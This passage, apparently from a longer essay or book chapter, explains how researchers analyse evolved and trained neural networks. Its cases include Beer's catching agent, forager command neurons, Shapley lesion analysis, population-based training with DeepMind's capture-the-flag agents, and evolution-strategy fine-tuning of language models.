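To explain the swings, Beer held an object still at each point in the agent's view, let the network settle, and noted which way the agent ended up moving. The resulting map has areas where the agent centers the object, areas where it moves away, and an area straight ahead where it stops. When the object is falling, it moves on before the network can settle, so the agent lags behind the movement the map predicts and overshoots. When Beer made the interneurons respond faster, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart.

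A circle enters the stopping area when the agent has nearly stopped swinging, and the agent stays under it. A diamond is wider, so it meets more of the rays sooner. This enlarges the areas of avoidance, which push the agent away before it can stop.

Beer turned to single neurons only after this. When the middle five rays or all seven touch the object, inhibition outweighs excitation in the interneurons, which creates the stopping area. The analysis also implied that in one direction, interneuron 12 ends the last swing before a catch by shutting off interneuron 9. Beer cut the connection between them just as the object entered the stopping area, and the agent avoided circles, as predicted.

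This explains most of how the agent works without giving each neuron a fixed job. Beer found no neuron that detects circles or corners, and no combination of interneurons that represents width. The same interneurons are active several times during both kinds of fall, and the effect of their activity depends on where the object is and how the agent has been moving. Thompson and Layzell had warned that evolved circuits might need this kind of explanation, and Beer's agent illustrates this better than their tone detector does.

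*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a useful standard for such claims. It defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Beer's account predicted catches at widths the search had never tested and the effect of a cut Beer had not yet made. The account is incomplete because Beer left interneuron 10 out of the analysis, although removing it lowers the agent's performance with circles from 95.08% to 88.77%.

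The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, called the analysis a tour de force, but said that tasks like this one seem at first sight to suit a more traditional breakdown into parts. Beer conceded that the task may be too easy to show whether agents need internal representations, since the object never leaves the agent's view. The foragers face a harder problem, because nothing in view shows them that they ate a meal three steps ago.

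### Command neurons

Successful foragers had two modes of behavior. When exploring, they walked in straight lines, ignored items to their sides and turned at walls. When grazing, they turned to examine items beside them and stayed within a small area.

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues forced neurons on or off and found that, in each successful forager, one neuron controlled the switch between exploring and grazing. Forcing that neuron on made the forager explore even when surrounded by food, and forcing it off made the forager graze even where there was no food. Biologists call a neuron that switches a whole pattern of behavior a command neuron, and have found examples in crayfish, lobsters and sea slugs.

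Some of the foragers had a sensor that reported their position on the grid, and others didn't. In both kinds, the command neuron was usually off inside the food zone and on far from it. Anyone who saw only a map of this activity could have concluded that both kinds were responding to location. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues tested this by moving the food.

| Arena | With a position sensor | Without a position sensor |
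|---|---|---|
| Food in the usual corner | grazes there | grazes there |
| Food moved to the north wall | still grazes in the old corner | grazes in the new place |
| Food in two places | grazes only in the old corner | grazes in one place, then the other |

The first kind of forager grazes because of where it is, and the second grazes because it has eaten recently. The researchers found these reasons for the foragers' decisions by creating arenas that the search had never used.

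They also worked out how the memory operates. Eating switches the command neuron off. An irregular signal from the rest of the network later pushes it past its threshold, and a strong connection to itself then keeps it on. In one forager, the neuron stayed off for an average of 4.74 steps.

The irregularity comes from the scattered food and poison and from a smell sensor that gives random readings in empty cells, not from the network, which contains no randomness. The foragers did about 10% worse when the researchers removed all the poison, even though they had less to avoid, because the command neuron's timing had depended on the poison.

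They then tested how good the neuron's timing was by replacing its own switching with a chance rule, under which it came back on with probability *p* at each step beside a wall and *q* at each step elsewhere. The best pair of values gave a fitness of 0.39. The forager's natural switching corresponded to *p* = 0.51 and *q* = 0.08, which was close to the best that the rule allowed. The forager scored 0.42 with its natural switching, so that switching had some useful feature that the rule did not capture.

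This is evidence about why selection favored the timing, since it shows that foragers with very different timing would have scored worse. But the evidence comes from a finished forager, and the Avida experiments showed that the reason a part survives can differ from the reason it first spread.

The textbook chapter *What Neuroevolution Can Tell Us About Biological Evolution?* states more confidently that command neurons emerged because foragers that kept the two modes separate found the food faster, avoided poison better and foraged more efficiently. This explanation is plausible, and command neurons appeared in run after run, which supports it. A direct test would compare the first ancestor that had a command neuron with a copy that lacked the mutation responsible.

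Evolved networks can also switch between modes without a command neuron. When the food was in the middle of the arena, foragers evolved to walk diagonally and still switched modes, but Aharonov-Barki and colleagues found no single neuron that controlled the change.

### Sharing the credit among neurons

In one of the foragers, fixing the command neuron at its average activity seriously impaired the animal, while fixing any other single interneuron this way had no significant effect. Yet the other interneurons together produced the irregular signal that set the command neuron's timing. Testing them one at a time missed this, just as single knockouts in Avida missed instructions that had a backup.

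The remedy is to disable neurons in many different combinations. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* introduced a way to divide the credit afterwards, called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it is a rule for sharing out what a group of players has earned together. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, explain the correspondence. The players are the neurons, and the worth v(S) of a group S is the performance of the network when only the neurons in S are intact. The contribution of neuron i is

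φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ(R))]

The sum runs over all n! orders R in which one could add the n neurons to an empty network, and Sᵢ(R) is the set of neurons that come before i in R. A neuron's contribution is the average improvement from adding it, across all these orders.

Suppose a forager has three neurons, A, B and C. C moves it toward food. A and B each keep it in the food zone after a meal, and either can do this alone. The intact forager scores 1. Without both A and B, it eats whatever it comes across and scores 0.4. Without C, it scores 0.

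| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Average** | **0.1** | **0.1** | **0.8** |

Single lesions would give A and B no credit, because each backs up the other. The Shapley value gives each of them 0.1, and the three contributions add up to the intact score of 1.

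But the Shapley values alone don't show whether a network has a backup. In this network, removing A and B together lowers the score by 0.6, three times the sum of their Shapley values. A different network, in which A, B and C add 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to the score regardless of one another, would have the same Shapley values.

Kaufman and colleagues use a second calculation, which compares one element's contribution when another is intact with its contribution when the other is disabled. In the example, A contributes 0 while B is intact and 0.3 once B is disabled, which reveals the backup. In the simple additive network, A contributes 0.1 either way.

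An earlier paper, *Who Does What?* by Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, estimated each neuron's contribution in three evolved foragers by finding the values that best predicted the damage from a sample of multiple lesions. For all three, the correlation between predicted and measured performance under new lesions was at least 0.99, and the command neuron made a large contribution. In two of the foragers, the motor neurons did more than move the forager, because the network's memory relied on signals about the forager's own movements. In the third, which had a position sensor, the motor neurons contributed almost nothing beyond movement.

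*Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, by Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin, applies the full Shapley calculation to networks of ten neurons. The foragers had to stand still on food for an exact number of steps, from one to six, before they could eat it. To disable a neuron, the researchers made it fire at random at its usual average rate, so the other neurons received the usual amount of input from it but no information. The longer the forager had to wait, the more evenly the credit spread across the network.

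These results help answer the how-question by locating the neurons that matter, but a contribution of 0.1 doesn't show what a neuron does. The contributions are also measured on a lifetime score, so a neuron's 0.1 could come from a single crucial step or from a little at every step. Finding the reason for a particular decision still requires experiments that change what the forager senses at that moment, such as moving the food or changing an object's width.

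### From ten neurons to hundreds

The full Shapley calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of neurons grows. Ten neurons have 1,024 combinations of intact and disabled neurons, twenty have about a million, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. Each combination also has to be tested over many lives, because the result of a single life is so noisy. At 5,000 lives per combination, even a ten-neuron network would require over five million lives.

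Researchers therefore estimate the values from a sample. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) did this for foraging networks with up to 100 elements. Kaufman and colleagues did something similar with data from real worms. They had results for 31 of the 256 possible combinations of disabled neurons and trained a program to predict the rest. Its predictions explained 65% to 80% of the variation in the worms' performance.

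Researchers can also study larger networks by watching their activity instead of damaging them. In *Explaining the Neuroevolution of Fighting Creatures Through Virtual fMRI*, Godin-Dubois, Cussat-Blanc and Duthen evolved creatures that fight one another. The creatures' bodies also evolve, and their networks have up to hundreds of hidden neurons and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers matched neurons to the stimuli that activate them and grouped these neurons into modules, much as a brain scan shows which regions respond to a sound or a picture. With this simplified map, they could recognize behaviors such as judging distance and structured communication between teammates.

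Activity can mislead, however, because a neuron may respond to a stimulus without affecting what the creature does about it. *Who Does What?* includes a small handmade network in which one neuron's activity closely followed the network's performance but played no part in producing it. A map like the one of the fighting creatures is a good way to choose which groups of neurons to disable, but disabling them gives stronger evidence.

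These networks are far smaller than current language models, which have billions of weights. Even for Beer's 16 equations, nobody can draw the full range of possible behavior. The analysis worked because the falls that actually occur involve only a tiny part of that range.

### Using the search history

Beer and the forager researchers worked mainly on finished networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues, much as Biderman and colleagues do, for studying how and why a network's mechanisms form. An investigator studying an evolved network this way can start with the log.

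One widely used method, NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies), keeps particularly helpful records. It starts with minimal networks and adds neurons and connections by mutation. Each new neuron or connection gets a number, called a historical marking, that stays with it in all descendants. The program uses these markings to line up matching parts when it crosses two networks with different wiring. *NEAT and HyperNEAT based Design for Soft Actuator Controllers* (2025) compares what evolved controllers for soft robotic parts do, measuring how far they make the parts bend and how well they cope with nine different parts.

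*Neurally Driven Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, a project at the Technion, used the markings to explain evolved networks. Its agents were two-wheeled vehicles with light sensors. In one task, a vehicle had too little energy to reach a target light and had to refuel by passing another light first. The project looked for generations when fitness jumped and examined what had changed in the network. It also looked for structures that appeared in many separate runs, such as one that measures the angle to a light. Finally, it sorted the parts of the network by age, on the assumption that older parts matter more. Using these methods, the project reduced the refueling network to its most important parts and explained the vehicle's behavior.

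The three clues differ in reliability. A structure that keeps appearing in separate runs probably does something useful. A leap in fitness narrows the search to a few changes, but some of those may have spread only because they accompanied a useful one, so an investigator still has to revert them one at a time. Age is the weakest clue because a marking records only when a connection appeared, and the connection's weight may have changed many times since. NEAT also makes new designs compete mainly with similar ones for a while, so a part can survive before it has proved useful.

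Age would be even less informative about the fighting creatures. Their genes describe a mathematical pattern rather than individual connections. The program calculates all the connections from that pattern, so a single mutation can alter thousands of weights.

Researchers can get better evidence of why selection favored a trait by changing what the search rewards and running it again, as Lenski and colleagues did with EQU. *What Neuroevolution Can Tell Us About Biological Evolution?* describes one such experiment, in which Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved networks to detect whether an eight-pixel image had an object on both the left and the right. Many of the networks had separate modules for the two sides. An engineer might assume that selection favored the modules because they improved performance.

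Clune, Mouret and Lipson ran the search with and without a second goal of keeping the total length of the connections short. This goal affected selection only a quarter of the time. After 25,000 generations, the networks that evolved with it were more modular than those selected for correct answers alone. Many of them also gave more correct answers, and they adapted faster when the task changed. The modules seem to have evolved mainly because they kept connections short, though they were also useful in the way an engineer would expect.

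The same chapter reports that modules also evolve without any reward for short connections when the search keeps switching between goals that share subtasks. A finished network might look the same in either case, so an investigator would have to know what the search had rewarded to tell which explanation was more likely for why a given network has modules.

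## Game-playing agents trained as a population

Random variation and selection set every weight in the foragers and in Beer's catching agent. In population-based training, gradient descent sets the weights, while selection determines which partly trained networks continue and how they train. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI company in London, introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017).

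Gradient descent has settings, called hyperparameters, that someone has to choose. One of the most important is the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the weights. If it is too low, training is slow, and if it is too high, the weights can overshoot good values. The best rate may change during training, so researchers often plan a schedule of rates in advance. Population-based training finds a schedule while it trains the networks.

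### What the gradient changes and what selection changes

The procedure repeats these steps:

1. Many networks train in parallel by gradient descent, each with its own weights and settings.
2. At intervals, the program scores every network.
3. A network with a low score copies the weights and settings of one with a high score. In one version, a network in the bottom 20% copies a random one from the top 20%.
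4. The program changes the copied settings at random, for example by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2.
5. The network goes on training from the copied weights.

Each training update has the form

θ ← step(θ | h)

Here θ is the list of weights and h is the list of settings. The gradient changes only θ. Selection changes h, and it affects θ only by replacing all of one network's weights with another's.

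Gradient descent and selection can also optimize different measures. Gradient descent needs a formula that shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error, while selection can use any score. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained translation networks, they selected them by BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that gradient descent usually cannot optimize directly.

A weight in the finished network has its value because gradient descent set it and because the networks that contained it scored well enough to survive. Gradient descent did not adjust the learning rate, so only random changes and selection can explain its value.

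### A log with two copy events

Suppose four networks learn a game in three rounds. After each of the first two rounds, the worst network copies the best. The learning rates in this invented log are in ten-thousandths.

| Round | A | B | C | D | Copying after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rate 5, score 31 | rate 10, score 40 | rate 20, score 35 | rate 40, score 12 | D copies B, rate × 1.2 |
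| 2 | rate 5, score 44 | rate 10, score 55 | rate 20, score 50 | rate 12, score 58 | A copies D, rate × 0.8 |
| 3 | rate 9.6, score 71 | rate 10, score 66 | rate 20, score 60 | rate 12, score 69 | none |

Network A wins. Its weights trained in B during round 1, in D during round 2 and in A during round 3, so their learning rate rose from 10 to 12 and then fell to 9.6. The program drew the factors 1.2 and 0.8 at random, though an engineer might see a sensible plan in the result, with a short warm-up followed by smaller steps. The only explanation in the log for the rate of 10 in round 1 is that it was the winner's rate. B may have led because 10 is a good rate or because it started with lucky weights, and D copied both the rate and the weights.

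The log is more useful for round 2. B and D began that round with identical weights and different learning rates, so the round was a small experiment. D won by 58 to 55. But chance also affects training, for example through which situations come up in the game. The programmer could rerun round 2 from B's saved weights, 20 times at each rate. If the average score were 57 at rate 10 and 54 at rate 12, D's win would have been luck. Rate 12 would then be a hitchhiker, which spread to A only because it came with good weights.

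This kind of inheritance can affect the entire population. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their experiments, and in both, all the final networks descended from a single starting network. The survivors therefore shared its early settings, whether or not those settings had helped.

### Thirty agents that play capture the flag

DeepMind used the method to train agents, which are networks that act in a game, to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to bring the other's flag to its own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their starting point. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes training 30 agents in two-against-two games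 on randomly generated maps. Each agent trained for about 450,000 games, or more than four years of continuous play.

A player takes 4,500 actions in a game, and the final result gives little guidance about which of them helped. Agents that trained on results alone learned nothing. So each agent also had its own table of rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or having the other team capture a flag. The researchers decided which events would earn a reward and which a penalty, and the program drew the initial sizes at random, between 0.1 and 10. Gradient-based reinforcement learning adjusted each agent's weights to increase

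expected total of γᵗ w(ρₜ) over the game

where ρₜ is the event at step t, w(ρₜ) is the agent's own reward for it, and γ, set to 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. Selection used a different goal, the probability that the agent's team would win. From time to time, the program compared two agents' ratings, and if one was sufficiently stronger, the other copied its weights, rewards and settings. The program then raised or lowered each copied value by 20%, with a probability of 5%.

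In a tournament with 40 experienced players, teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans. After six hours of practice on a single fixed map, two professional game testers could beat the agents consistently by working out their usual routes and avoiding them. The testers didn't need to know how or why the agents chose those routes. When the map changed every game, the testers won 25% of the time, even after 12 hours of practice.

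Fast reactions and good aim could have explained the agents' success. The agents hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans. To test the role of aim, Jaderberg and colleagues made some of the agents' successful tags fail, a kind of knockout. The agents then won less often, but still more often than people with similar accuracy. *Capture the Flag*, a DeepMind post by Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) on the paper's publication in Science, describes agents trained with a delay of 267 milliseconds, similar to human reaction times. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents.

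### What the rewards explain

Anyone can read an agent's 13 rewards. Early in training, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. This reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for the opponents capturing a flag both doubled.

These numbers show what gradient descent was pushing an agent toward at that stage of training, but they explain much less about what the finished agent does in a particular game. An agent that ignores a dropped flag and chases an opponent might do so because tagging earned a high reward, or because the opponent was blocking the way home. To find out which, an investigator would have to replay the moment with the opponent somewhere else. The last reward table also only partly explains the agent's habits, because the weights still contain the effects of every earlier table.

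A losing agent copied the winner's weights, settings and rewards all at once, and on average fewer than one of the 13 rewards then changed. A smaller pickup reward could therefore have spread because it produced better players, or because it happened to belong to an agent that was already better. The first explanation may well be true, since beginners have to learn to pick up the flag, but experts who pick it up for its own sake waste time they could spend winning.

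To find out, researchers could copy one agent partway through training, vary only the pickup reward between copies, train them all further, and compare how often they won. The closest test in the paper compares evolved rewards with the game's standard points, using agents otherwise built and trained in the same way. In a version of the game without opponents, the agents with evolved rewards captured an average of 23 flags per match and the others captured 14. Evolving the rewards appears to have helped, but this comparison covers all 13 rewards at once.

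### Looking inside the agents

The rewards are only a small part of each agent, so Jaderberg and colleagues also studied the networks directly. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had the flag, and applied each to five moments from the recent past to the near future. For each of the resulting 200 features, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the activity inside the network. They credited the agent with knowing a feature if the probe was accurate. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases, for example, scored 91%, where guessing would score 50%. The same probe scored 70% on an agent that had trained only against itself.

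Probes can show what information is present in the network, but not whether the network uses it. The game displays the status of the flags on the agent's screen, so a probe for flag status could succeed merely because the network passes along that part of the picture. Other features require the network to combine the current image with information stored in its memory. An accurate probe for one of these is more impressive, but it still isn't evidence that the agent would act differently without the information.

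Jaderberg and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity alone could identify a game state with more than 97% accuracy, and found four. One was active when the agent's teammate held the flag. After 45,000 games, this kind of information was spread across many neurons, but by about 200,000 games a single neuron represented it.

Jaderberg and colleagues report no knockout tests of whether this neuron makes the agent escort its teammate. Such a test would hold the neuron at its inactive level while the teammate carried the flag. If the agent's behavior didn't change, the neuron might be a by-product, or other neurons might do the same job. The forager researchers could claim that command neurons caused behavior because they had forced those neurons on and off. The same kind of test is worth running here because the selective neurons in image classifiers turned out to be harmful leftovers from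 early training.

The researchers came closer to the reasons for the agent's decisions by calculating how much a small change in each pixel would alter the network's outputs. The agent's prediction of its future reward was sensitive to the flag, other players and the on-screen information, and which of these mattered depended on the situation. This shows what influenced one output at one moment, but only for tiny changes to the picture, not for much bigger ones such as removing an opponent.

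To describe what the agents did, the researchers divided games into two-second clips, and a program sorted the clips into 32 groups of similar behavior. Some groups matched familiar human tactics, such as waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then almost disappeared. DeepMind suggests in its post that the agents had learned to cooperate in a more complementary way.

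Saved copies of the agents could show whether gradient descent or selection removed the habit of following teammates. If individual agents came to follow less often between copy events, gradient descent removed the habit, perhaps because the rewards had changed. If the agents that followed their teammates kept losing and then copied agents that didn't, selection removed it.

### Replaying a schedule

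A learning-rate schedule is easier to test than a neuron, because anyone can use it to train a new network. Network A's schedule was 10, 12, 9.6. Each of the following tests would require training many new networks from random weights.

| Test | Rates in the three rounds | What a lower score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 10, 12, 9.6 | Below A's score: A also benefited from copied weights or luck |
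| Final rate only | 9.6, 9.6, 9.6 | Below the replay: the earlier rates helped |
| Shuffle | 12, 9.6, 10 | Below the replay: the order matters |
| One change | 10, 10, 9.6 | Below the replay: the rise to 12 helped |

Ho, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Population Based Augmentation*, used replay to train better image classifiers. Their populations evolved a schedule for distorting the training pictures, such as by rotating them or changing their colors. The researchers then discarded the evolved networks and used the schedule to train new, larger ones. On a standard set of small photographs, one of these networks had an error rate of 2.58%, compared with 3.08% for the same design trained with simpler distortions.

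So the schedule itself was useful and had not just accompanied good weights, but this doesn't show that the timing of the distortions mattered. AutoAugment, a rival method that uses a fixed mix of distortions throughout training, reached 2.68%. Shuffling the schedule would test the effect of timing more directly.

In their 2017 paper, Jaderberg and colleagues trained networks on a set of three-dimensional games, using the final settings from the start. These networks did worse than those trained with the full method. This could mean that the earlier settings mattered, but the full method also had the advantage of copying weights.

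A recent experiment with language models helps distinguish between these explanations. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained populations of eight models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. On one set of tasks, they too found that the final settings beat the original ones but fell short of the full method. On a set of puzzles, they ran a version that copied weights but never changed the settings. The table gives the average percentage of test puzzles the models solved late in training.

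| Method | Well-tuned initial settings | Poor initial settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 75.4 | 40.9 |
| Copying weights, settings fixed | 77.7 | 70.1 |
| Copying weights and changing settings | 77.6 | 76.4 |

Changing the settings added about six points when the initial ones were poor, so some of the changes clearly helped. It added nothing to the average when the initial settings were good.

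Xu and colleagues plot the evolved schedule for the run with good initial settings. The learning rate rises early and then falls, as in network A's history. They observe that early on the population tended toward large updates that needed little compute, which made training faster, and later toward more careful ones, when useful signals became rarer. Such a schedule might help for these reasons, but models with fixed settings did equally well on average in this run, so the rise and fall may have been drift or hitchhiking. The comparison involves only one population of each kind, so a small benefit is still possible.

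*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) also shows how controls can rule out plausible explanations. It describes a population of eight learners that practiced a series of tasks and retained earlier skills unusually well. Variety in the population does not explain this, because on several of the tasks where it retained the most, its members behaved more alike than those of the other populations. The learners also took turns, so each made only an eighth of the usual number of updates. But a single learner with equally few updates forgot as much as one with the usual number, so the reduced number of updates does not explain the retention either.

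### A preference for quick gains

Evolved schedules often cut the learning rate early, and researchers have a well-supported explanation based on selection. Lowering the rate usually improves a network's score at once, because the weights settle into the nearest good arrangement. Keeping the rate high gives the network a better chance of finding a superior arrangement, but the benefit comes later. Selection happens long before then, so networks with low rates win and the others copy them.

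In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) trained populations of models on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. The populations began cutting the learning rate almost immediately, and the resulting schedules gave an average accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. They then changed the fitness function for part of the population to reward fast improvement instead of a high current score. The new schedules reached 76.5%, which supports their explanation of the early cuts.

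Here, the reason the schedule was selected is a good argument against using it. The capture-the-flag paper lists the same short-sightedness among its method's limitations. Some of the agents' rewards may therefore have spread because they helped agents win games soon after a change, even if other rewards would eventually have produced better players.

Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, found that the problem grows with the length of training. They compared population-based training, using populations of 32 simulated walkers and runners, with random search, in which 32 agents keep their initial random settings and never copy one another. On a two-legged walking task, population-based training scored 3,822 points after 50 million steps and random search scored 3,309. After a billion steps, population-based training scored 3,870 and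 random search 7,005, and population-based training was behind on four of the five tasks.

They also let agents copy weights while every agent kept the same default settings. On two tasks, this beat a group of agents that never copied, so copying lucky agents was enough to produce a gain. Performance on those tasks fell when the search could also change the settings. An investigator who saw only the full method's schedules might have wrongly assumed that the changes in settings had helped and tried to explain how.

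Doulazmi and colleagues solved this by dividing the population into four groups that make their comparisons at different intervals, from every million steps to every 50 million. When an agent in a slow group copies one from a faster group, it takes the weights but not the settings. In their tests, this rule did better than one that always copied the settings with the weights.

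## A language model fine-tuned by random perturbation

In population-based training, random changes reach only the settings, and gradient descent sets the weights. An evolution strategy applies random changes to the weights themselves. For years researchers used it only on networks of up to a few million weights, because a blind search among billions looked hopeless. Then Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used it to fine-tune whole language models with up to eight billion weights. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular task.)

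### One step of the search

At each step, the program makes N copies of the model, usually 30, and adds random noise to every weight in every copy. The copies all answer the same training questions, and each copy's reward is its average score. The program then moves the original model toward the noise in the copies that scored above average and away from the noise in those that scored below:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (α/N) Σᵢ Zᵢ εᵢ

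Here θₜ is the list of weights after t steps, and εᵢ is the noise for copy i, with one random number per weight drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Copy i has the weights θₜ + σεᵢ, so σ sets the strength of the noise. The size of the move is set by α. To get Zᵢ, the program subtracts the copies' mean reward from copy i's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the copies' rewards. It then discards the copies.

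In this invented step there are four copies and two weights, and only weight A affects the answers.

| Copy | Noise on A | Noise on B | Reward | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 46 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.7 | 46 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 54 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 54 | 1 |
| **Average of Z × noise** | **0.75** | **0.25** | | |

Weight A rises by 0.75α because higher values of A led to better rewards. Weight B rises by 0.25α only because its noise happened to be higher in the copies with higher values of A. The same formula produces both changes.

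The method has a close link to gradient descent. Let F(θ) be the reward of a model with weights θ, and picture a cloud of noisy copies around it. The average reward over the whole cloud is

F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

where E is the average over all possible noise. The gradient of this smoothed reward is

∇F_σ(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

The formula works because moving the center of the cloud toward a copy makes similar copies more common, which raises the average reward if those copies do well. The right-hand side contains only rewards and noise, so a program can estimate it from a sample of copies. F can jump because an answer is either right or wrong, but its average over the cloud changes smoothly. Qiu and colleagues standardize the rewards and absorb the 1/σ into α, which gives the update rule above. Their search therefore follows the gradient of the smoothed reward on average, although 30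 copies give only a very rough estimate of a gradient with billions of entries.

The researchers tested seven models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. They compared the evolution strategy with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. One model with three billion weights solved 10.0% of the puzzles before tuning, 32.5% after the best GRPO run and 60.5% after the evolution strategy.

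Later comparisons were less one-sided. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, usually by less than five percentage points.

Other researchers have made the method faster and applied it to bigger models. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used a simpler form of noise that speeds up training about a hundredfold for billion-weight models with large populations. They also trained a small language model from scratch with as many as 1,048,576 copies per step. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on a model with 14 billion weights.

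### A complete record in 24 kilobytes

Qiu and colleagues store random seeds instead of the noise, as Such and colleagues did with their Atari networks. In Sarkar and colleagues' version, the computers send one another only the rewards, and each rebuilds all the noise from known seeds.

A complete record of a run can therefore be tiny. With 30 copies and 100 steps, it consists of 3,000 seeds and 3,000 rewards. At four bytes per number, that is 24 kilobytes, while the weights of a model with four billion of them take up about eight gigabytes. Given the starting model, the code and the settings, anyone could in principle rebuild the model at every step, along with all 3,000 noisy copies. (An exact match would also require the same rounding in the arithmetic.)

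As with the Atari networks, none of these 6,000 numbers is a reason. The training questions influenced the tuned model only through the rewards, which carry very little information. If each copy answers 200 questions and each answer is right or wrong, a reward has 201 possible values, so 3,000 rewards contain at most 22,953 bits, or less than three kilobytes.

An analyst could try to recover the credit by checking whether copies with a higher value of a given weight tended to earn higher rewards. This works for weight A in the small example but fails in a language model. Over 3,000 copies, chance produces correlations of about 0.02 between a weight's noise and the rewards. If the reward depends slightly on all four billion weights, the true correlation for a typical weight is at most about 0.00002, a thousand times smaller.

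The log may not contain any copy that was better than the original. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, compared the copies at each step with the model they came from. Early in training, some copies scored higher than that model. Later almost none did, yet the model kept improving. This can happen because the formula compares the copies only with one another. In the small example, if the original model had scored 57, all four copies would have been worse, but the update would have been the same.

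Dailey and colleagues explain the paradox by the huge number of weights. Each noise list contains billions of random numbers, so all the lists have almost the same magnitude, and noise of that magnitude damages a well-tuned model by a similar amount in nearly every direction. This damage largely cancels when the program compares the copies, and the remaining differences indicate which directions help. The program then averages the noise lists, which shrinks their irrelevant parts. With the usual settings, the resulting step is only about one eleventh as large as the noise in a single copy, so it does much less damage.

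They also tried moving only toward the best of the 30 copies, scaled down to the usual step size. The model improved, but less than with the full average. This limits what an investigator can learn from earlier versions of the model. Thompson and Layzell found their best clue in the first circuit that responded to frequency. With a tuned language model, an investigator can rebuild 100 successive versions but may find no successful copy that explains the step from one version to the next.

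### Similar accuracy, very different weights

Two methods can teach a model the same task but change the model in different ways. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compares an evolution strategy with GRPO on Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion weights. The four tasks, each with 200 training questions, were Countdown, mathematics problems, chemistry questions, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The table gives the percentage of test questions the model answered correctly after training on one task.

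| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution, 100 steps | Evolution, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

With 300 steps, the evolution strategy did at least as well as GRPO but used about 11 times as much computation. The 100-step version used 3.7 times as much as GRPO.

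Hoy and colleagues then trained the model on all four tasks in turn, with 100 evolution steps for each, and measured how far the weights had moved from the originals. This distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, was 87 to 107 times greater with the evolution strategy than with GRPO.

The evolution strategy also spread its changes across many more weights. GRPO left about 88% of the weights within 0.00001 of their original values, while the evolution strategy left only 2% to 4% that close. Stable rank, which roughly counts the independent patterns in a table of changes, averaged 1,078 to 1,100 for the evolution strategy and 60 to 103 for GRPO. The two methods moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions.

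Hoy and colleagues tested whether the two tuned models lay in separate regions of good solutions by blending their weights in different proportions, such as half from each. Accuracy changed smoothly from one model to the other, and some blends did better than both. There is therefore no region of bad models between the two solutions, and most of the distance between them seems to have little effect on these tasks.

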